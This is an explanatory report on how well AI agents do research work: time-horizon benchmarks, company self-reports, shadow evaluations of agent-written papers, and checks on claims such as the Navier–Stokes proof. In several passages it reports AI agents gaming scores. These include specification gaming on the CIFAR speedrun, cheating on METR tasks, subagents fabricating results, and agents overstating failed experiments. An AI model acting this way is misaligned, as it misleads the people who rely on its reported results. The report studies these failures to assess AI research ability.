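Agents have found it harder to improve training methods that many people have already worked on. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. Between May 2024 and mid-2026, 82 improvements cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR (2026) used this contest to introduce the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and worse value above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six models started from a recent record, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs.

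Careful checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would buy a gain of about 4 per cent, so the agents fell well short of what people could do with the full budget. RE-Bench had shown a similar pattern, in which agents did better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones.

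METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain because it relies on interviews with two contributors and on Claude Opus 4.6's guesses about how much work each record took. If improvements get more expensive as the easy ones run out, the average cost of past records would also understate what people would have to pay to beat the latest one. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

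Newer models may do better. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest, in which models try to train an image classifier to at least 94 per cent accuracy in less time. The record was 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat it, so the testers gave them an easier starting point of 2.59 seconds. Claude Fable 5 did best, but it also led in specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a scoring rule while defeating its purpose.

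In some contests, agents also know beforehand that a better result is possible. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, starting from 3,290. The agents had to find their own improvements, but they knew from a claimed record of 2,600 that a better method existed. A researcher working on a new problem doesn't know whether a better method exists, and may spend months looking for one in vain.

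### METR's time horizon

A 56 per cent success rate at recreating programs can't be compared directly with a 1.5 per cent gain in training speed. METR puts different tasks on a common scale by measuring how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then had models attempt them. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

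The tasks came from three collections. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that one contains 66 small steps in software work that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, while the RE-Bench tasks take up to eight hours. Models nearly always succeed on the shortest tasks and fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write that curve is

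P = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon (the value of *t* at which *P* is one half), and *k* sets how sharply *P* falls as *t* increases.

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of four hours and *k* is 1. Its chance of success on a one-hour task is 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 80 per cent, so its 80 per cent horizon is one hour. Its 99 per cent horizon is under two and a half minutes. The length of task the model can handle could therefore be anything from a few minutes to half a day, depending on how many failures its users can tolerate. The 50 per cent horizon is useful for comparing models, but horizons at higher success rates matter more for an agent working without supervision.

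The horizon measures a task's length by how long it would take a person, not by how long the model works on it. When Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree in 14 hours, the relevant length was the 2 to 17 weeks the job would take a person.

The 2025 study found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR later revised its tasks and estimates, and *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released from 2024 onwards, roughly a tenfold increase each year.

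#### Why the latest values are unreliable

METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To measure the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for the model. The best models now complete most of METR's tasks, so the estimate depends on a few very long ones. Adding more is slow and expensive because someone must find skilled people and time them on jobs that last days or weeks.

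Cheating makes the problem worse because an agent may pass a task by finding the answers or interfering with the scoring, and METR has to decide how to count that run. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the cheating runs count as failures, 50 per cent if they are left out and 70 per cent if they count as successes. With *k* equal to 1, the horizon would be about 7, 16 or 37 hours, respectively.

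This example is invented, but something similar happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which equals about 16 months of progress if horizons double every 3.5 months. A range that wide is almost useless for judging whether progress sped up or slowed down over the past year.

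METR hasn't concluded from this that progress has stalled. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described the abilities that matter for AI research as improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

### How AI companies measure their own agents

AI companies can study the work their researchers actually hand over to agents, which is missing from benchmarks. The disadvantage is that the companies choose the definitions, collect the data and decide what to publish.

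OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This means that a person has already chosen the problem and can correct the system along the way. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

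A later OpenAI report, also called *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents finished tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied a great deal between kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
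| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

Ease of checking doesn't fully explain this pattern. Agents did worst on code for running a finished model, even though such code is fairly easy to test, since it has to give the right output at an acceptable speed. Kong and colleagues find that AI systems are most capable when tasks are structured and externally checkable, but OpenAI's figures suggest that these conditions aren't enough when the work involves a large, complicated codebase.

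These success rates are less reliable than benchmark scores. For the September report, an AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Even a human expert may well struggle to tell whether the work was right in those cases. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article from the Russian technology site iXBT, points out that the kinds of task researchers hand over also change as agents improve. If researchers start giving agents harder jobs, the success rate will understate how much the agents have improved.

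#### Real work and the METR trend

OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours, while METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google show that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI systems can do in practice. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart had predicted.

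Naam is right that an 11-hour horizon doesn't mean people should hand over 11-hour research jobs. But the two figures measure different things. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas a researcher's request may be vague or rely on things that only colleagues know. OpenAI's rate also counts only work that an agent finished without help, so a task that needed one short correction lowers the rate. The difference between the figures roughly indicates how much people still contribute by explaining and correcting, which a benchmark's designers do in advance.

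A small test at Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, though two of them had the highest scores on its capabilities index.

#### Anthropic's index and outside checks

According to Anthropic, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, and none of the work reached level 5, full autonomy. These figures are self-reported too, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

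Anthropic's employees also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how this affects research output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all his economic models imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's total output. That is a large effect, but much less than eightfold, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

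That autumn, an outside group, METR, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

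METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own index, but other researchers can't fully check it. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

Employees' impressions of their own productivity are much less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right if AI sped up about 55 per cent of the work twelvefold and the rest took as long as before, since Amdahl's law then gives an overall speed-up of about two. The best internal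 model was also new, so its full effect might not have appeared yet. Or people may be poor judges of how long their work would have taken without AI.

OpenAI surveyed 101 of its researchers about what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months, a question whose answers may be harder to exaggerate. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that the agents multiply output by about 1.7 (1 / 0.6). The question was hypothetical and the survey covered a different company, but the result is much closer to twofold than to twelvefold.

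### Who sets the research agenda

All these success rates are for work that somebody wanted done. METR's early-2026 study found no evidence that leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas, and OpenAI's September report is consistent with that finding. It states that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and its usage data show that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

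METR's later assessment of Anthropic didn't contradict the earlier evidence. METR concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

In iXBT's account of the later OpenAI report, researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of the main ideas. But specialists in pretraining, the first and largest stage, had developed some solutions together with an agent, and one said that the agent had suggested important ideas. Another believed that he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all confident that this would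 last.

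## What happens when an AI system is given an open research question?

The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly worked on tasks that a researcher had already defined. An open research question leaves an agent with much more to decide. Suppose the group with the small arithmetic model asks an agent to write a paper explaining why models learn arithmetic so badly from web text. The agent has no score by which to measure its progress.

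The system first has to decide what would count as an answer. It could look for one kind of page that causes the damage, or test whether the text contains too little arithmetic, and these require different experiments. It also has to decide how much evidence it needs, such as whether results from one small model are enough or the explanation has to hold for larger ones. Finally, it has to decide when to give up on an explanation, which is difficult because a failed experiment can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the experiment was too small to detect a real effect.

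Small experiments can easily lead an agent to the wrong conclusion. Suppose two of its six ideas would work, and it tests each idea with an experiment that detects a real effect only 30 per cent of the time. The chance that it misses both good ideas is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. If the experiments detected real effects 90 per cent of the time, the chance would be 1 per cent. An agent with an open question can write a paper saying that none of the ideas work, whereas one trying to raise a score would at least see that the score hadn't moved.

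### Review by the people who asked the question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors review the agent's work. The agent can't look up the findings or remember them from training, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

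The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to a conference, where reviewers judge them without knowing who wrote them. But conference decisions depend a lot on luck. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

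Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Each paper's authors wrote down its main question, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set a budget. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had $3,000 of credit for running the model, separate credit for GPUs, full access to the web, and five days, which the team later extended to six. It could check its remaining time and money and hand parts of the work to other agents, called subagents. One subagent acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

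In trial runs, agents settled on an approach too quickly, so the team told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

The first question came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and was about personas, the stable patterns in how a chatbot behaves. They asked whether one could break personas down into separate traits, measure those traits, and control them by changing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The agent had to produce a method and evidence about whether the traits were independent and could be combined. It also had to test whether the traits affected a behaviour it hadn't trained for.

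The second question, from the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables such as clinical or financial records. These models receive some rows with the right answers and predict the answers for new rows without further training. If the new rows differ too much from the old ones, accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off only when accuracy has dropped, and does so before anyone knows the right answers for the new rows. The alarm also had to depend on a property specific to these models, so that the same idea would work worse, or not at all, on other kinds.

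### Six days on the TabPFN question

The agent began well. Its first ideas resembled the authors' early approaches, and most of them used signals from inside the model, such as how much attention it pays to each labelled row. The agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within the first fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then committed to a paper reporting that such signals don't help, and did not look for another approach after that.

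The agent spent the rest of the run defending and polishing that conclusion. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, it traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed them. It sent its first draft to the AI reviewers and went through ten rounds of revision, each ending in a "weak reject". When a test on a second model briefly seemed to reverse the main finding, the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. It declared the project finished with three and a half hours left. The team then gave it another 24 hours, and its own reviewer returned one more "weak reject". The agent submitted the final version with two hours left and 59 per cent of its model credit unspent.

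The paper made two negative claims. The first was that no alarm can detect a change in the relationship between the rows and their correct answers if the rows look the same as before. This is true, but it hardly needs experiments, because when nobody knows the answers, an alarm can only check the rows.

The second claim was that alarms using the model's internal signals do no better than alarms that ignore them. The agent had tried a few signals that failed, and Viet Nguyen, the Toronto researcher who reviewed the paper, called the step from those failures to this conclusion "a huge leap". The individual results were probably right, since he knew from his own work that those signals don't work, but they couldn't support such a broad conclusion.

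The agent also proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions. Nguyen thought it was either identical to one published method or a fraction of another. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data and 0.60 on data with real changes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agent reported that the alarm beat two existing methods on the artificially altered data. However, the agent had written its own version of at least one of those methods, even though the original code was public, and that version may have performed worse than the original.

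The original authors rejected both papers.

| | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "reject" | 1, "strong reject" |

### Good engineers with poor judgment

The agents handled the engineering better than expected. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators, and nine of the eleven who answered the question about likely failures expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. Neither agent got stuck. They ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of GPU-hours without trouble and collected reviews by email. The only technical problem that needed a person was a bug in OpenClaw. The literature reviews also impressed the original authors, though the finished papers cited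 far fewer works than the originals (36 versus 69 for TabPFN and 16 versus 52 for personas).

The agents also reported their results honestly. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. Both agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the data didn't support them. The personas agent produced a result that interested its reviewer, David Africa. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not. Africa knew of no published paper with this finding.

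The main weakness was in deciding what to test and for how long. The personas agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but after encouraging results from the first, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It then studied five traits it had picked by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and mostly measured each one by counting words from a list. Africa pointed out that this could be circular. A model trained on cheerful text will appear more cheerful when you count cheerful words, whether or not its behaviour has changed in any deeper way.

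He also noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The agents tended to test their most ambitious ideas first, with small or artificial data. A weak test of an ambitious idea often finds nothing, so they kept moving on to safer ones.

The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. In the TabPFN run, for example, it objected that six failed statistics don't establish that nothing works, which is essentially Nguyen's complaint. But it listed serious problems alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One of the outside tools was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

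The agents sometimes responded with new experiments. After an early rejection, the personas agent ran several stronger tests that the reviewer had asked for. One compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. During the extra day, the agent also spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed. The agents could revise details and even give up a main claim, but neither abandoned its whole approach while it still had several days to find another.

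The agents left much of their budgets unused, and the reason is unclear. The personas agent spent only a little over a third of its model credit. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who can't edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. The agents also lost track of instructions as the days went by. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Only one agent used the paid review it had been given.

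These failures seem surprising because the same model roughly matched the best human experts on TasteVal. The most obvious of the many differences between the two tests is that a poor choice of data on TasteVal would have affected the score within minutes. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to recognise by itself that its data were too weak to answer the question, but it learned this only from reviews, which it didn't treat as urgent.

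#### A second model and scaffold

The team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the problems. Whenever the agent stopped early, software restarted it and gave it a new AI review of the paper.

This agent, by contrast, spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying out different hypotheses, and by the time it began testing one on a larger scale, it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. The draft had badly formatted figures, no appendices and no notable new contribution. It reported a negative result, like the earlier paper, and the AI reviewer rejected it. The agent made one clear improvement by finding and using a dataset with real changes in it.

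Kirgis and colleagues argue that more resources wouldn't have changed the main results, partly because the Claude agents didn't use what they had. That reason doesn't apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran out of money just when it needed larger experiments. A bigger budget might have helped it, or it might have spent the extra money on more hypotheses.

### How much the set-up could explain

Two papers are a very small sample, and both required original methods. Agents might do better on research that extends earlier work in small steps. The original researchers also had months and far more computing power than the agents, although the agents only had to answer one question from each paper.

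The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. This seems to have affected their reviews. Africa wrote that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper, in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review. A reviewer without his own paper on the subject might not have minded. Africa and Nguyen also co-authored the evaluation.

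Still, prejudice alone can hardly explain scores of 2 and 1. Anyone who reads the papers can see many of the faults, such as the five hand-picked traits and the jump from six failures to a general rule. The AI reviewer, which had no rival paper to defend, found many of the same faults, though its review was milder overall. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and the material from the personas run so that others could judge. They withheld the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs because the original paper wasn't public yet.

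Some of the core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to start improving itself at a runaway pace any time soon. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they acknowledge that this view could have influenced the study's design and their reading of the logs. To limit the effect, they brought in collaborators with other views and collected predictions beforehand. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30 per cent chance of a "weak accept" or better. The collaborators still disagree about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became fixed on an early belief and couldn't use the feedback. The team says it would like "adversarial collaborators" in the core group for future rounds.

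The design also required the agents to submit a paper and gave them no way to report failure, which may have pushed them towards presenting failed experiments as a finding. A human researcher could have dropped the project.

#### Would a stricter scaffold have helped?

Cong Lu, co-creator of The AI Scientist, thinks the agents didn't have enough guardrails. He says in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, that a more constraining scaffold, like his own system's, would easily solve some of the problems. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that when an agent does better or worse, it is generally hard to know which of its components is responsible.

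The team replies mainly that a second model in a second scaffold failed in similar ways, which makes a fault in OpenClaw a less likely explanation. The OpenClaw bug forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the personas agent only five times, yet both papers were poor. But OpenClaw and Codex are both general-purpose scaffolds that leave most decisions to the model, so the comparison doesn't test Lu's suggestion. After the trial runs, the team also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of the changes seemed to address the basic problems.

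Lu is probably right about some of the failures. Software could easily enforce a page limit, block writing for the first 48 hours, or prevent an agent from stopping with most of its budget unspent. It is much less clear that such rules would have led the TabPFN agent to a seventh idea, or helped it recognise that its data were too artificial. Rules also shift some of the work back to people. If a programmer decides in advance that an agent must start again after three rejections, the agent no longer has to recognise a dead end itself. This matters little if the rule works for any project, but a rule written for one question would be closer to human help with the research.

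It is not yet known whether newer models would do better. Claude Opus 4.8 performed best in the team's early trials, but Anthropic had stronger models by then. The team didn't test Claude Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. More reasoning did help, and trial runs without it produced papers so poor that the team didn't ask the original authors to read them. The next round is to include more papers and newer models, among them Claude Opus 5. According to Huxiu, Kapoor also points out that the study didn't test research taste in the sense of choosing which question to study, because people gave the agents their questions.

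### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

Lu's own system has done better with reviewers. Its creators submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, where the reviewers didn't know which papers were machine-written. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the creators withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

Workshop acceptance is a lower bar than the one set by the shadow evaluations. Workshops generally accept less developed work than the main conference, and this one accepted 70 per cent of submissions. If The AI Scientist's three papers were as good as the average submission, and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent, and about two would be accepted on average. One acceptance is therefore no evidence that the system writes better papers than the typical author at that workshop, but three papers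 are too few to conclude that it writes worse ones.

People also chose what to submit. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) notes that researchers picked three promising ideas out of 40 that the system had generated. Nobody knows how the other 37 would have done. The AI Scientist had no human help with its code or text, so the acceptance is evidence that a system can turn an idea selected by people into a passable paper.

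The AI company Intology reports that its system Zochi passed a harder test when ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, accepted one of Zochi's papers for the main programme. People helped to prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the conference's reviewers.

### Four projects, three failures

Trehan and Chopra describe their failures as well as their success. They wanted to see how far language models could get with simple tools and little scaffolding. They used models from 2025. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, hypotheses, plans and evaluations, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code and the papers.

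The selection was even more careful than for The AI Scientist. The system combined pairs of published papers into as many as 15 ideas in each of three fields, and language models narrowed these down to three per field. Trehan and Chopra then consulted the researchers who had written the original papers and settled on four ideas.

Three of the four projects failed. One was supposed to combine a world model with a method for planning ahead, but training hit its time limit after 1 per cent of the steps. The coding agent then replaced the design with a simpler, standard method, so the project no longer tested its original idea. In another, the plan called for training on fixed recordings, although the system it built on has to learn by interacting with its environment. The agents also went ahead with one comparison when their baseline was scoring 95 per cent below its published level, which made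 the result meaningless.

These agents claimed success when their experiments had plainly gone wrong, and described modest results as the first of their kind. In the shadow evaluations, Claude Opus 4.8 did almost the reverse. It withdrew its positive claims and hedged so heavily that Africa struggled to tell what it had found. Newer models may report their results more honestly, or the difference may come from the later team's instructions, which required the main agent to double-check its subagents' work. In both studies, the agents often ended up working on an easier problem than the one they had started with.

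The fourth project became a paper about detecting jailbreaks. It explained why one detection method, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, can fail on models with stronger safety training. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted it along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. Three AI reviewers gave it 4, 4 and 6 out of 6, and a human expert gave it 4.

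The jailbreak paper also reported a negative result, so a negative result alone doesn't explain why the TabPFN paper failed. The jailbreak paper made a claim about one existing method and explained why that method failed, while the TabPFN agent tried a few signals and made a claim about all such signals. The standards were also different, since the jailbreak paper competed only with other AI-led work.

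Trehan and Chopra rated the AI's share of the experimental design, execution and writing at 95 per cent or more, but the small human share included some of the most important decisions. People ended most of the failing experiments, although the system had an agent for deciding what to do next. They also toned down the paper's claims. In the one project that succeeded, the agents' output was at one point unusable, and no agent flagged this until a person stepped in.

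## What counts as verifying a new scientific claim?

A system working alone would have to notice unusable output itself, and then answer four more questions before anyone could rely on its paper:

- Does the evidence exist as reported? Someone must have run the experiments, and the numbers in the paper must match the records.
- Does the evidence support the claim? The results might have another explanation, or cover fewer cases than the claim does.
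- Would the result recur? Another group that did the same work should get roughly the same answer.
- Is the result new? Nobody should have known it already.

A result can pass some of these checks and fail others. Suppose an agent working for the group with the small arithmetic model rewrites the messy web pages in cleaner English. It trains ten models on the old pages and ten on the rewritten ones, and the models trained on the rewritten pages score 4 points higher in arithmetic on average. The agent concludes that clear prose helps a model learn to calculate. The evidence exists, since the logs contain all twenty runs with the right scores, and the result recurs when a second group repeats the work and gets a rise of 3.8 points.

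But the language model that rewrote the pages had also corrected any wrong sums on them. When someone rewrites the pages again and leaves the sums alone, the rise disappears, so the evidence never supported the claim about prose. A literature search then turns up an older paper showing that correct sums in the training text improve arithmetic, so the true explanation isn't new either.

A claim can also be true without evidence, as when an agent makes up its measurements and happens to be right.

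A result could pass all four checks and still matter very little, for example if everyone who uses the small model gives it a calculator.

### What each kind of check guarantees

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* ranks checks in eight tiers, based on whether passing the check means the claim is true and how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right.

| Rung | Check | What a pass establishes |
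|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms |
| 2 | Executable test | The program or prediction was right on the cases tested |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulation | This sample, or this simulated system, gave this reading |
| 4 | Comparison with cited sources | The sources exist and contain what the claim takes from them |
| 5 | Learned scoring model | The result resembles others that deserved a high score |
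| 6 | Human expert | A competent reader found the claim convincing |
| 7 | Agreement between agents, or logs | Other agents agreed, or a record shows that a step took place |
| 8 | A model's own opinion | A language model rated the work highly |

Only a pass on the first rung implies that the statement is true. On the second rung, an equation might predict new measurements well without being the real physical law, because many equations can fit the same data. On the fourth, an AI system might identify a real shadow on the lung in a chest X-ray and still give the wrong diagnosis.

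With weaker forms of verification, the agent can influence the judge. A well-written paper can mislead an expert, and a language model may follow instructions hidden in the paper it is judging.

Some automatic checks are weaker evidence than they seem. For instance, models that predict protein shapes attach a confidence value to each prediction. A high value means that the model was often right about similar proteins in the past. If the new protein is unlike any of those, a wrong prediction can still get a high value.

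One system can depend on several of the checks that the ladder ranks. For example, an agent that schedules telescopes may choose a target, and the follow-up observation shows whether it chose well. If the agent also explains what the light from that target means, the observation does not check that explanation. According to the survey, people often make the mistake of trusting the explanation because the choice of target passed its check.

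The order is most useful for comparing two checks on the same claim, but it can mislead when the checks answer different questions. In the example of the rewritten pages, the arithmetic test, on the second rung, measured the scores correctly. A person exposed the mistake by noticing the corrected sums, a check that would rank lower, on the sixth rung. The top three rungs also can't show whether a result is new, since a proof checker will accept a theorem from 1850.

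### Proofs that software can check

Mathematics is the main field with the strongest kind of check. Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that software can check. Each step of a Lean proof must follow from definitions, earlier theorems or basic axioms by fixed logical rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any of them fails. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, or on how confident they were.

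Lean's kernel checks the proof of a formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Suppose an agent is trying to prove something about primes greater than 10 but mistakenly writes "divisible by 10" in the formal statement. No prime is divisible by 10, so the statement covers no numbers, and Lean will accept a proof that every such prime equals 7.

Real mistakes can be much subtler. Lean defines subtraction on natural numbers so that 3 − 5 is 0, because natural numbers can't be negative, and a formula copied from a textbook may therefore change its meaning without causing an error. Someone who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. They also have to confirm that the proof adds no assumptions. This is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

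#### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. One problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased system had proved that such a breakdown can happen. OpenAI published both a written proof and a version in Lean.

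According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. Translating the solution into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours, much less time than the search.

A person still has to compare the Lean statement with the official problem. The Clay Institute published four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one would solve the problem. In A and B, smooth flows stay smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. In C and D, a flow can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI says it proved C and D.

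The condition on the force is easy to get wrong. If the Lean version allowed the force to become infinite, it would be no surprise that the fluid's speed did too, and the theorem would be close to worthless. Even a faithful version would show only that a fluid can break down under a smooth force, which is enough for C and D but doesn't show that a fluid with no outside force can break down.

Early reports disagreed about whether the result was settled. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* stressed that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute hadn't accepted it. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned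 nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof to be technically correct. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

The same mathematicians said they had learned very little from it. The written proof is 166 pages long and very hard to read. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Mathematicians had hoped that a solution would bring new tools for understanding complicated flows, which a certificate of correctness doesn't provide. The result answers an important question, but its value to other researchers still depends on further work by people.

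#### Where the ideas came from

Lean also can't show who had an idea first. OpenAI said it turned to the Millennium problems after hearing rumours on 1 September that other people had solved two of them. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using AI models, including OpenAI's Codex, to work on a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI recognises that they were first on that problem.

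Buckmaster questioned how quickly OpenAI had reached a similar result. Business Today's *OpenAI says it cracked 90 year old, Navier Stokes maths problem* reports that he also raised the concern that information from the pair's Codex sessions might have influenced OpenAI's work. OpenAI denies this, saying that no person or agent on the project looked at user data and that its proof is very different from the pair's. It acknowledges, however, that it can use de-identified data to improve its models.

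The proof is equally correct either way, so reading it can't settle this. An outsider would need to know what the model was trained on, and only OpenAI has those records.

#### 722 manuscripts at once

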